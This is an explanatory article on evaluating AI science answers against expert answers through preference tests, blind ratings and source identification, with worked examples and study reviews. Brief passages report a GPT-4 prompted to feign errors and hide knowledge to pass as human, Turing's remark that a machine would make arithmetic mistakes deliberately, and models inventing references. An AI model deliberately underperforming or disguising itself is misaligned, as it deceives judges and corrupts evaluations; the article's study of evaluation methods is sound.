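# Comparing AI answers with expert answers in science: preference, blind rating and source-identification tests

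## What preference, rating and source-identification tests ask

Evaluators can test language models, the AI programs that write text in reply to a question, by comparing their answers with experts' answers. An evaluator gets one answer to a scientific question from a model and another from an expert, then gives both to judges. The judges may say which answer is better, score each one on a scale, or guess which came from the machine. Evaluators use this method when a question has no answer key, which is usually the case when answers are a paragraph or longer. Medical researchers used a version of it in the 1970s, and its best-known precursor dates from 1950.

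### Why long answers resist a key

Some science questions have an answer key, so answers to them can be scored without an expert. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016) describe a competition in which programs answered multiple-choice questions from eighth-grade science, for pupils of about thirteen. Each question had four options, one of them correct, so guessing would score 25%. The winning program scored 59.31%.

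Answers are harder to grade when they can be expressed in more ways. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), which tests models on the physics of nuclear fusion, covers four types of answer: numbers, expressions, equations and explanations in words. A correct number may have different units or rounding. Two expressions may look different but be equal, such as ln(a/b) and −ln(b/a). Multiplying an equation through by a nonzero constant keeps it true, but multiplying an expression by one changes its value. A careful grader can handle these cases. But explanations in words have "no canonical wording", so the grader has to decide whether the required claims are present and whether the physics is still correct when paraphrased.

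One remedy is to write a longer key. *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level problems, gives each research problem a rubric, a written list of criteria worth ten points in all. The grading model is instructed to treat the rubric as the gold standard even where the rubric seems wrong. This makes the scoring consistent, but any mistake or gap in the rubric becomes a mistake in the score. Gaps can remain even when several experts contribute to a key. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on questions about research papers on microbes and cancer, and merged three experts' responses into each reference answer. The manual check of the models' answers still needed a separate category for points that the research paper supported but all three experts had left out, which a strict key would not credit.

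Evaluators therefore rely more directly on experts. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why the developers of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, did so. They could compare the program's answers with what eventually turned out to be correct, or with what a human expert said when given the same information. Comparing answers with the eventual outcome often fails, although it seems better. A patient may die after the best available treatment or recover after a poor one, and the laboratory may finally grow a rare bacterium that no sensible doctor would have expected. The developers therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even where both turned out to be wrong.

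Comparing a model's answers with experts' answers can show that other experts consider them equally good, but it cannot show that either is correct. Judging the two answers side by side does have one advantage over marking the model's answer against an expert's text, because a judge can prefer the model's answer when it makes a good point that the expert missed.

Comparing is also easier than scoring. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, note that long research reports are hard to score in absolute terms because there is no single correct answer, and that a judge who only has to say which report is better doesn't have to learn and apply a precise definition of each quality. In their own experiment, which compared AI systems with one another, overall preferences worked best for ranking whole systems, but to find out about a particular quality, such as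 whether the citations supported the claims, they had to ask the experts about it separately.

### One question, three tasks

Schoenick and colleagues give an example of a question that the top three programs in their competition all got wrong: "What do earthquakes tell scientists about the history of the planet?" The option marked correct was that the continents are continually moving. Without the options, it is a fair example of a question with no answer key. Suppose a geologist wrote the first answer below and a model wrote the second (both are invented).

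> Answer 1. Most earthquakes happen in narrow belts, which are the edges of plates. You can tell from the way a fault slips which way each side is moving. If you combine this with the magnetic stripes on the sea floor, you can trace the motion backwards and see that the continents used to be somewhere else.

> Answer 2. Earthquakes provide important evidence that Earth's surface has changed over time. First, they cluster along the boundaries of tectonic plates, which shows that the crust consists of separate moving pieces. Second, their depth reveals how plates interact: the deepest earthquakes occur at mid-ocean ridges, where plates pull apart. In summary, earthquakes show that the continents have moved and are still moving.

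Answer 2 is easier for a newcomer to follow, but it contains an error. Earthquakes at mid-ocean ridges are shallow, and the deepest earthquakes occur where one plate sinks beneath another.

A *judge* is whoever compares or rates the answers, and an AI model can fill the role. *Blinding* means keeping from the judge who or what wrote each answer. Twenty blinded judges with some training in geology might respond like this:

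| Task | What the judge decides | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference test | Which answer is better? | 12 of 20 choose Answer 2 |
| Blind rating | How accurate is each answer, from 1 to 5? | Answer 1 averages 4.7, Answer 2 averages 3.2 |
| Source identification | Which answer came from the model? | 18 of 20 say Answer 2 |

The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one side's answer, so the model's win rate here is 12/20, or 60%. If judges may not declare a tie, the preference test is a *forced choice*. The model clearly loses on accuracy. Judges identify the source correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator who ran only the preference test would report that the model beat the geologist, and one who ran only the accuracy rating would report the reverse. We can't tell from preferences alone whether the judges who chose Answer 2 missed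 the error or noticed it but cared more that the answer explains what a plate boundary is.

In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a human source such as a question-and-answer dataset. The judges identified ChatGPT's answer in 90% of the English pairs and found it more helpful in 57%. The figures were 98% and 72% on open-domain questions, and 97% and 23% on medical questions. Judges identified ChatGPT's answers almost equally often in these two subjects but preferred them far less often in medicine, so a high identification rate is very little evidence of which answers judges prefer. The study was small, with about 30 questions per subject and two to five judges on each, and it tested an early version of ChatGPT. The eight people whom Guo and colleagues call experts were frequent ChatGPT users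 with no stated training in medicine or the other subjects, and they chose the answers that seemed helpful to them, so their verdicts are poor evidence about correctness.

A wrong answer can just as easily pass as human-written. Without "First" and "In summary", and with a typing error added, Answer 2 could pass for a note from a geologist in a hurry, but it would still contain the false claim about ridges. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, did something similar in five-minute typed conversations. They instructed the GPT-4 model to use slang, make occasional spelling errors and avoid seeming too knowledgeable, especially about languages and mathematics. Judges took it for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s. Of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts,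 43% concerned linguistic style and 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. These were casual chats with no scientific question to answer, but passing as human partly by hiding knowledge doesn't show whether a system's science is sound.

### Three precedents

The identification task comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Their answers are typewritten so that their voices don't reveal who is answering. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. This comparison, which people tend to forget, makes the human game the benchmark for the machine's, a more careful design than counting how many people the machine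 fools. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

Turing knew that the imitation game rewards answers that resemble a person's. One of his sample questions is to add 34957 and 70764, and the answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105621. The correct sum is 105721. He later says that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes deliberately, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. The game would therefore be unsuitable for testing a calculator's accuracy.

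The evaluation of MYCIN is a good early model of blind rating. Before it, MYCIN's developers had run two studies in which specialists reviewed the program's advice knowing that it came from a computer. Approval was about 75% both times, below the 90% the developers had hoped for, but they could not tell what the figure meant. Some reviewers seemed to hold the program to a stricter standard than they would a colleague; one objected that a computer lacked an adequate sense of how sick the patient was. The developers also had no score from good human experts for comparison.

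The third study dealt with both problems. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the results, and an edited version, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, describes the design. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases of meningitis, and MYCIN prescribed for each from a written summary. Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with any reference books they liked and no time limit. The treatment each patient had actually received was the tenth prescription. These human prescriptions were the study's *human baseline*, a term that covers both the experts' answers and the conditions under which they produced them.

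Eight specialists from other institutions then received the ten prescriptions for each case, in random order and in a uniform format. They did not know that a program had written any of them. Each specialist first recorded their own recommendation, then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. This gave 800 judgments, 80 for each prescriber.

| Prescriber | Judged acceptable or equivalent | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
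|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 of 80 (65%) | 0 of 10 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | 1 of 10 |
| Research fellow | 48 of 80 (60%) | 1 of 10 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 of 80 (57.5%) | 0 of 10 |
| Resident | 36 of 80 (45%) | 1 of 10 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 0 of 10 |
| Medical student | 24 of 80 (30%) | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN's 65% looks like expert work beside the faculty's average of 55.5%, though it would look mediocre by itself. Its lead over the best faculty member was only two judgments out of eighty, on ten cases. A statistical test ruled out all ten prescribers being equally good, but it didn't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, and Yu and colleagues say only that MYCIN "compares favorably" with them. The last column provides a check that most studies of long answers lack, because the laboratory eventually identified the infections.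 Ratings can differ widely from that check, since the lowest-rated faculty member never missed a treatable infection.

On average, any two judges gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59% of the time, a figure not corrected for chance agreement. When the developers later scored the specialists' own recommendations by the votes of the other specialists, the average was about 70%, so a score of 90% was out of reach with that panel.

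Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, combined Turing's question with expert judges. A member of the US National Academies and a computer both answer a second member from the same field, who poses problems and asks for explanations as one would with a colleague. The judge then tries to say which is which. There are contests in three fields, for example astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology, and the computer passes if in at least one of them the judge cannot choose reliably. This settles a matter that Schoenick and colleagues complain Turing left open, namely who does the judging. (People can take such tests too: the sociologist Harry Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, as Collins and Evans (2015) recount in *Expertise Revisited I*.)

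Feigenbaum noted that a computer well beyond human level would fail the test. Judges could easily pick it out because it would offer plausible and rigorous theories that no human had yet reached. A high detection rate can therefore mean that the machine's answers are worse, that they are better, or only that they differ in format, for example by having more headings.

### The order of a study

A study that uses these tasks on scientific questions involves the following steps.

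1. The evaluators choose questions and obtain expert answers, and they record how long the experts had, what they could look up and what they knew about the purpose.
2. They remove clues to the source and bring the two sets of answers into line on length and layout, as far as they can without changing the content.
3. They recruit judges, who may be specialists, lay people or other models. The same pair of answers can get a different verdict from each group.
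4. The judges state preferences, or rate each answer on one quality at a time, or do both.
5. The judges say which answers came from the model. This question should come last, because it tells them that a machine took part. The analysis separates real detection (sensitivity) from a habit of answering "machine", and a claim that judges cannot tell the sources apart needs an equivalence test.
6. The evaluators decide what the scores say about the model's scientific ability, given the questions they set and the experts they managed to recruit.

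## Choosing the questions and the expert answers to compare against

Evaluators either ask experts to write questions for the test or collect questions that people have really asked. Questions written for the test are clearer, but experts tend to write ones they know can be answered. *OpenScholar* (2024), which describes a system that searches research papers and writes answers with citations, includes two sets of questions written by experts in biomedicine and neuroscience. The experts picked papers from their own areas and wrote questions that the papers suggested. Each question therefore starts from a paper the expert already had, whereas working scientists often don't know whether anyone has studied their question.

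Questions from real users are less clear. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on climate change, took its questions from the logs of a public chatbot. One user asked: "How does CESM1 Large Ensemble work? What global climate models compose it?" CESM1 is a single climate model, and the ensemble is many runs of it from slightly different starting points, so it isn't made up of different global models. The user may have meant the parts of CESM1 that simulate the atmosphere, the ocean and so on. A good answer has to clear up this confusion, and judges may disagree about what the user was asking.

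Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked sixteen contract law professors to each write eight questions of the kind students bring to office hours. The researchers kept forty, ten in each of four categories, and avoided niche topics. Selecting questions this way gives researchers some influence over the result, so it is safest to finish the selection before anyone has seen a model's answers.

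### Recall, dispute and training data

Two of the four categories tested recall, one of particular cases and statutes and the other of general doctrine. The third was hypotheticals, which require applying the law to new facts. In one, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. The fourth was policy questions, about why a rule exists. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models tested, did only slightly better on cases and statutes (77% of comparisons won) than on hypotheticals (74%), even though a model is trained on far more text than any professor can remember.

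On disputed questions, a judge may prefer the answer that matches the judge's own view. Huebscher and colleagues sorted their questions into those answerable from authoritative sources (36%), those requiring technical sophistication (35%) and those still actively debated (29%). An AI judge ranked the systems in much the same order on all three types. Evaluators can only make this comparison if they label the questions beforehand.

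If a model's training data included a question together with a good answer, the model may only be repeating that answer, a problem called *contamination*. Having read the relevant science is acceptable, since the expert has read it too. The experts who wrote OpenScholar's main comparison set were told to ask about the most recent literature, which works only until the next model is trained. Hypothetical questions with invented facts remain useful for longer. Keeping the questions private also works, but then outsiders can't inspect them. As a compromise for benchmarks used in regulation, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes disclosing how the questions were sourced, how difficult they are and whether anyone tested for contamination, but not necessarily the questions in current use.

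### Who answers, and under what conditions

"Expert" can mean a tenured professor or a second-year postdoc. Twelve doctoral students and postdocs, each with at least three years of research experience and several publications, wrote OpenScholar's human answers. They also wrote the questions they answered, so they knew the topics. The law professors each answered ten questions written by colleagues. They could mark topics they did not teach, and excluding answers on unfamiliar topics made little difference to the results.

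The two studies differ most in how long experts spent on each answer. OpenScholar's experts spent an average of 56 minutes per answer and could search the web and the literature. Salinas and colleagues told the professors to expect to write for no more than three minutes per answer and to avoid research if they could, while one of the two models, NotebookLM, could consult the course's casebook. Answers written in three minutes are a fair baseline for what a student hears after class, but weak evidence of what a professor could write in an afternoon.

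Pay affects effort, but reports of it can be hard to interpret. *OpenScholar* gives an average of $35–40 "per person". Twelve people wrote nine answers each, for a total of 108, and each answer took 56 minutes on average, so each person worked for more than eight hours. The experts earned less than five dollars an hour if the payment covered all nine answers, but an ordinary professional wage if it was for each answer. Reporting an hourly rate would have avoided this ambiguity. By contrast, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used reviews by "well-compensated" experts that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good.

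Experts' use of AI is the hardest condition to control. OpenScholar's experts were told not to use language models, but that doesn't show that they complied. Evaluators can supervise the writing, which is expensive when each answer takes an hour, or use answers written before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If those older answers were published, however, they may be in the model's training data. The developers of PaperQA2, another system that searches the literature, used a different kind of existing text, comparing its articles on genes with Wikipedia's.

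The table gives the conditions for these studies, for the MYCIN trial of the 1970s and for a biology comparison by OpenAI.

| Study | Who wrote the human answers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN trial | Five specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student | Any reference books, no time limit |
| *OpenScholar* | 12 doctoral students and postdocs, each in their own field | 56 minutes on average; search allowed, AI barred; $35–40 "per person" |
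| Salinas and colleagues (law) | 16 professors who taught from the same casebook | About 3 minutes; research discouraged |
| King and Worthington (peer review) | Expert reviewers | Well paid; reviews judged unusually good |
| OpenAI's biology comparison | Experts | Answers drawn from the three with the highest scores |
| Huebscher and colleagues | Mostly doctoral students and postdocs, plus some climate volunteers | Edited an AI draft with AI help; the top-ranked answer was used |

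### What choosing the best answer does to a win rate

Three of these baselines used answers that were better than a typical expert's, or at least ranked higher, which makes the model's task harder. To see how much harder, suppose that three experts answer every question, that each answer has a definite quality, and that judges always prefer the better one.

Take a model whose answers vary in quality exactly as the experts' do. Against one expert answer picked at random, it wins 50% of the time. Now put it against the best of the three. There are four answers in all, and each is equally likely to be the best of the four. The model wins only when the best one is its own, so it wins 25% of the time. (Multiplying ½ × ½ × ½ gives 12.5%, which is wrong. The three comparisons share one model answer, and an answer that has already beaten one expert is probably a good one.)

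To calculate the win rate of a model that is better than the experts, we assume that quality is normally distributed for both, with the same standard deviation, which we use as the unit of quality. If the model's average is higher than the experts' by d, the difference between a model answer and a random expert answer has mean d and standard deviation √2. The model's win rate is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For a model that wins 75% of the time, d/√2 = 0.674, so d = 0.954.

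Suppose the model's answer to one question is z standard deviations above the model's own average. It is then z + 0.954 standard deviations above the experts' average, so it beats any one expert answer with probability Φ(z + 0.954). Once the model's answer is fixed, the three comparisons are independent, so it beats all three expert answers with probability Φ(z + 0.954)³.

| Model's answer on this question | Beats a random expert answer | Beats the best of three |
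|---|---|---|
| Poor for this model (z = −1) | 48% | 11% |
| Average for this model (z = 0) | 83% | 57% |
| Good for this model (z = 1) | 97% | 93% |
| Averaged over all values of z | 75% | 54% |

The last row weights each value of z by how often it occurs. For the same model and the same experts, a reader told "75%" would conclude that the model is well ahead, while a reader told "54%" would conclude that the two are about level.

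The effect of drawing from the top three answers, as OpenAI did, depends on how many answers there were to begin with. If there were only three, all of them are used and there is no selection. If there were ten, a model equal to the experts would beat the best answer 1 time in 11, the second best 2 times in 11 and the third best 3 times in 11, which averages to 18%.

In practice the effect is smaller than these figures suggest, because the scores used to pick the "best" answer are unreliable, but it can still be large. In the law study, the two models won about 75% of comparisons with professors overall, but the strongest of the sixteen professors won 51% of comparisons with them. (This is a comparison with the best person, not with the best answer to each question.) Either baseline, average or best, is legitimate if the report is clear about which one it used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025),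 a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, calls for a justification when the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's. Another option is to give the model three attempts and use its best, which brings a model as good as the experts back to 50%.

### CLINB: experts who edited a model's drafts

In CLINB, both selection and AI help shaped the baseline. Google DeepMind researchers and academic climate specialists released it in November 2025. Six senior academics, five of them climate scientists with leading roles in major climate assessments, chose about thirty chatbot questions on each of six topics. Two larger groups wrote and compared the answers. The forty "Experts" were mostly doctoral students and postdocs in relevant fields, and the seventeen "Advocates" were recruited from people who run public workshops about climate science.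 Nine of the Advocates had doctorates, but as a group they knew the subject in less depth than the Experts.

For each question, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted an outline, which a person edited. The model then turned the outline into a draft of about 300 words, which the person edited with web search and the same model as an assistant. Huebscher and colleagues call the results "hybrid" answers. They had to include references, and could include images and run to about 500 words. Each question received at least three hybrids, 92% of them by Experts. The researchers added one answer that the model had produced alone, using search, and one in which it merged all the others. This made 1,330 answers in total.

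The Experts and Advocates then compared the answers in pairs, never judging their own, and marked at least one way the preferred answer was better. They recorded 8,654 preferences, about two for each pair of answers. The preferences were often circular, with one answer beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. On the question about CESM1, the answer with the most votes named the wrong atmospheric component.

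A hybrid answer ranked first on 70% of questions, compared with 19% for the model's own answer and 11% for the merged one. A hybrid would rank first about that often by chance, because most of the answers were hybrids. The published totals imply roughly 200 questions, with nearly five hybrids among the six or seven answers to a typical question. The average ratings also show no clear gain from human editing. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, the Experts' hybrids averaged 1007, the model's own answers 1033 and the Advocates' hybrids 1044. The Advocates had searched more and added more evidence, and Huebscher and colleagues suggest that motivation made up for their shallower knowledge.

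For the main test, the researchers compared the highest-ranked hybrid for each question with answers from six 2025 models. Using the highest-ranked hybrid introduces the selection effect again. An AI judge compared all seven systems using a rubric for each question. The Experts judged 1,976 comparisons among the top five, and the senior scientists re-judged 72 where the Experts and the AI judge had disagreed.

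| System | AI judge | Experts | Senior scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| Best hybrid answer | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

Elo ratings are relative to the systems compared, so they are best read down each column. The Experts rated the hybrids level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and well above GPT-5. The senior scientists rated the hybrids last, though the margins of error exceeded 100 points and the sample consisted entirely of disagreements. Huebscher and colleagues side with the senior scientists. They suspect that the Experts had grown used to Gemini's style while editing its drafts and penalised GPT-5 for being terse and lacking images.

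The Experts' ratings of separate qualities support part of this. For images, they gave the hybrids 1486 and GPT-5 633. For knowledge, they gave the hybrids 831, the lowest of the five, and GPT-5 975. So even the judges who preferred the hybrids to GPT-5 overall thought the hybrids were weaker on science.

The models were weakest at sourcing. They answered without web search, so they produced references from memory and invented between 10% and 25% of them. o3 did worst. Most models left out images when they were optional, and when images were required, 50% to 80% of the image links were false. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on references, and the Experts rated its citations far above those of the hybrids, which had the fewest citations. The sources were difficult to check because up to half were inaccessible, some of them behind paywalls.

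Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the leading models "match or exceed the performance of PhD level humans" in knowledge and presentation. The data don't quite support this, because no person in the study answered without AI. The study compares strong models with people who revised a weaker model's drafts, so CLINB can't show whether those people would have written better or worse answers alone.

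### Signs of a weak baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and the resources they had. If a report leaves these out, there is little reason to trust the word "expert" in it. Other signs are visible in the results themselves:

- **The time doesn't fit the task.** Three minutes may be enough to say when an offer becomes irrevocable, but nobody can review a literature in that time.
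- **The model could look things up and the experts could not.** Part of its lead may then come from access to sources.
- **Specialists do no better than people with less training.** In the MYCIN trial the medical student came last, as one would hope. In CLINB the Advocates' answers rated at least as high as the Experts', which suggests that effort limited the answers more than knowledge did.
- **Colleagues think the human answers are bad.** The law professors flagged 12% of one another's answers, on average, as likely to harm a student's learning, and one professor's answers drew a rate of about 40%.
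- **Only one person answered each question.** In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, a second human reviewer raised only 26% of the points that the first had raised. A single expert's answer will likewise miss much of what other experts would have included, and a model can win by covering some of it.

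## Hiding the source and matching length and style

Evaluators hide whether a model or an expert wrote each answer because judges treat the same text differently depending on the name attached to it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured this effect with literary texts. The French writer Raymond Queneau retold one story about a bus passenger in ninety-nine styles. The researchers picked thirty of these versions and had GPT-4 write its own in the same styles. They asked 556 people and thirteen AI models which version in each pair matched the style better. Some judges saw no author names, some saw the true names, and some saw the names swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared as Queneau's.

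| Names shown | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI judges choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The texts were the same in all three conditions and people were randomly assigned to a condition, so the labels must have caused the differences. Swapping the true names shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and AI judges' choices by 34.3, so AI judges need blinding at least as much as people do. Queneau's fame may explain part of the effect on people. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but they tested only AI judges.

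The effect was smaller for answers to general questions. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) used 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, in fields from engineering to the humanities. In the study, 846 people chose between a human answer and a model's, and about half could see which was which. Both groups preferred the models' answers, but the informed group did so less strongly. Knowing the source raised the log-odds of choosing the human answer by 0.109, a change of at most 3 percentage points. The researchers calculated the margin of error by grouping participants by gender, but this method needs far more groups, so the figure's precision is unclear.

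An AI label can lower or raise readers' opinion of a text. In *Human or machine?*, translations labelled as AI work scored 12.35 out of 15, and those labelled as human work scored 13.67. But in *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts trusted a text more when the researchers told them that a model had helped to write it. When readers were told nothing about the source, they often became suspicious, even of abstracts that people had written alone.

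In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) had five hospital physicians rate models' answers about their own difficult cases. The median rating was 4 out of 5 whether or not the physicians knew the source. However, the blinded and unblinded stages used different cases, and in the blinded stage trained researchers ran the models instead of the physicians. Answers in the blinded stage also cited about 15 sources each, compared with about 3 in the unblinded stage. These differences could have hidden an effect of knowing the source.

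The effect varies in size and even in direction, so evaluators can't subtract it afterwards, and the only safe option is to hide the source. Many reports don't say whether the source was hidden. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* covers 142 evaluations, of which 41 reported blinding and 80 gave no information about it.

### Cues that remain without the name

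Deleting the name may not be enough to hide the source. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT's answers with physicians' answers to 70 questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. They deleted giveaways such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and put the two answers in random order. The three doctors who judged the answers still recognised ChatGPT's in at least 69 of the 70 cases and preferred the physicians' in at least 68.

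A judge who simply disliked AI would have produced the same figures. There is other evidence that the physicians' answers really were better, since ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. But we can't tell how much of the near-unanimous margin came from errors like this and how much from knowing the source. (The model was GPT-3.5, in versions from 2023, so the result says little about current models.)

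Krichevsky and colleagues did not ask the doctors how they recognised ChatGPT. Length is an obvious candidate, but there are several others.

| Cue | How it can reveal the source | Simple precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Length | ChatGPT's median answer in Hannover had 186 words, the physicians' 77 | Give both sides the same word limit |
| Headings and lists | The model uses bullet points where the expert writes a paragraph | Put both answers into plain paragraphs |
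| Tone | The answer opens by praising the question | Delete the praise on both sides |
| Citation format | One answer has full references, the other says "see the 2019 review" | Use one reference style |
| Typing errors | A hurried expert makes them and a model rarely does | Correct the spelling on both sides |
| Phrasing | The sentences are vague or formulaic | None without rewriting the answer |

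Phrasing is the hardest cue to remove. *Confidence without consensus?* describes earlier research in which blinded reviewers detected ChatGPT's abstracts largely by their vague and formulaic wording. Such impressions also mislead people. In *LLM or Human?*, readers sometimes inferred from fluency or word choice that a model was involved.

Evaluators should randomise the order of the answers, so that a judge's habit of choosing the left-hand one doesn't favour either side. A computer can do this, as in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a study of radiotherapy questions. Nobody should judge their own answer, because people recognise what they wrote. It also helps if judges don't know that a model is involved. The specialists who rated MYCIN's prescriptions did not know, and Haverals and Martin kept the word "AI" out of everything their unlabelled group saw. Hiding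 the model's involvement is harder now that many judges expect it in any such study.

### Checking whether the blind held

The simplest check is to ask the judges to guess the source after they have finished scoring. Ozcan and Allaf (2026) did this in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, which compared Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three orthodontists scored the models' answers, which were labelled only with codes such as R001. Each orthodontist then saw thirty of the answers again and guessed which model had written each one, or chose "unsure". They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, while random guessing among three models would be right 33% of the time.

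Ozcan and Allaf conclude that the blinding worked. The result rules out the near-perfect recognition that occurred in Hannover, but the orthodontists may still have identified the source of some answers. All three did better than chance, and thirty answers is a small sample. Someone who gets 47% of thirty answers right could have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 64%. The chance rate also depends on how "unsure" responses are counted. If an orthodontist is unsure about six answers and guesses the other 24 at random, we expect 8 correct answers out of 30, or 27%, so 33% is the right comparison only if the unsure answers are left out. Ozcan and Allaf probably did leave them out, since no whole number of answers out of thirty gives 42% or 38%, but they don't report how many there were. The study also included no human answers, so it can't show whether orthodontists would recognise a model's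 answer beside a colleague's.

Judges form beliefs about the source even when they can't identify it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) took readers' letters and experts' replies from a Swedish newspaper's advice column and had a GPT-4 chatbot answer the same letters. The 43 psychologists and psychotherapists who rated the replies identified the source correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance, but they preferred the reply they believed to be an expert's in 93.55% of cases. Prejudice may explain some of this preference, but clinicians may also have decided that a reply they liked must have come from an expert. Haverals and Martin could separate these two effects because they controlled the labels, whereas Franke Föyen and colleagues only recorded what the clinicians believed.

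The check matters even if every judge is prejudiced. Suppose judges always choose the answer they think a human wrote. The model then wins exactly when they guess wrong, so its win rate is 100% minus their rate of correct guesses. If they recognise the model 99% of the time, it wins 1% of comparisons, however good its answers are. If they guess at chance, it wins 50%. The prejudice then favours neither side, but it still hides real differences in quality by pulling the win rate towards a tie.

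Judges also respond to the content of the answers, so they may rate human and AI answers similarly even when blinding partly fails. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, clinicians recognised both human and model messages more often than chance but gave them similar ratings, averaging around 4 out of 5.

### Matching the answers before or after writing

Evaluators can control length and style before anyone writes by giving both sides the same instructions. This avoids editing the finished answers, but a limit that suits a brief expert may force the model to leave out useful material, and the result then applies only to short answers. Any limit should apply to both sides. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians a guideline of 150 to 250 words but set no limit for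 a system built on GPT-5.1. The system's answers were longer and scored higher, averaging 4.37 out of 5 against 3.58 for the clinicians. Adjusting for word count did not explain the gap, but equal limits would have left a much smaller difference in length to adjust for.

Researchers can also edit the answers afterwards. Franke Föyen and colleagues removed bullet points and other signs of AI writing from the chatbot's replies. In their blinded stage, Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave human and model answers the same layout, length and language style. The physicians then rated the human answers somewhat higher for reliability and clarity, although the overall medians were equal. OpenScholar's developers shortened some of their system's answers, and researchers studying peer review have rewritten human reviews in a model's style.

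Editing answers to match their length and style can change the science. In the invented earthquake example from the start, the model's Answer 2 has 61 words and Answer 1 has 55. An editor can make them equal by deleting "First", "Second", "In summary" and "over time" from Answer 2, which changes nothing that matters. But the editor could also shorten it by deleting the clause about mid-ocean ridges, which contains the error. The model would then get credit for a correct answer that it didn't write. If an AI model does the editing, it may also correct an expert's mistake or drop a caveat. A specialist should therefore check that each edited answer makes the same claims as the original.

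### Adjusting the result statistically

The third remedy leaves the answers alone and estimates how judges would have chosen if the surface features had matched. Let Δx be the difference in some feature, such as length, between the model's answer and the expert's. The usual equation is a logistic regression:

logit P(model preferred) = α + β·Δx

Here logit P is the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). The coefficient β is the change in the log-odds for each unit of Δx, so it measures how strongly the feature is associated with judges' choices. The constant α is the log-odds that judges prefer the model's answer when the two answers are the same length (Δx = 0). The adjusted win rate is 1/(1 + e^(−α)), which is 50% when α is 0 and higher when α is positive. With several features, the equation has a separate β·Δx term for each.

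Suppose Δx counts doublings of length, so Δx = 1 means the model's answer is twice as long. Suppose also that the regression gives α = 0.4 and β = 0.7 (both invented).

| Length of the model's answer | Δx | α + β·Δx | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the expert's | −1 | −0.3 | 43% |
| Same as the expert's | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Twice the expert's | 1 | 1.1 | 75% |
| Four times the expert's | 2 | 1.8 | 86% |

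If the model's answers were always about twice as long, the evaluator would observe a win rate of 75% and report an adjusted rate of 60%. But that 60% would be a guess about answers of equal length, which nobody had seen, and the evaluator could hardly estimate β from the data. To estimate α well, evaluators need some comparisons in which the lengths are close. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated a single pair of answers, about 290 words from the AI and 55 from the human. No regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of source with only one pair.

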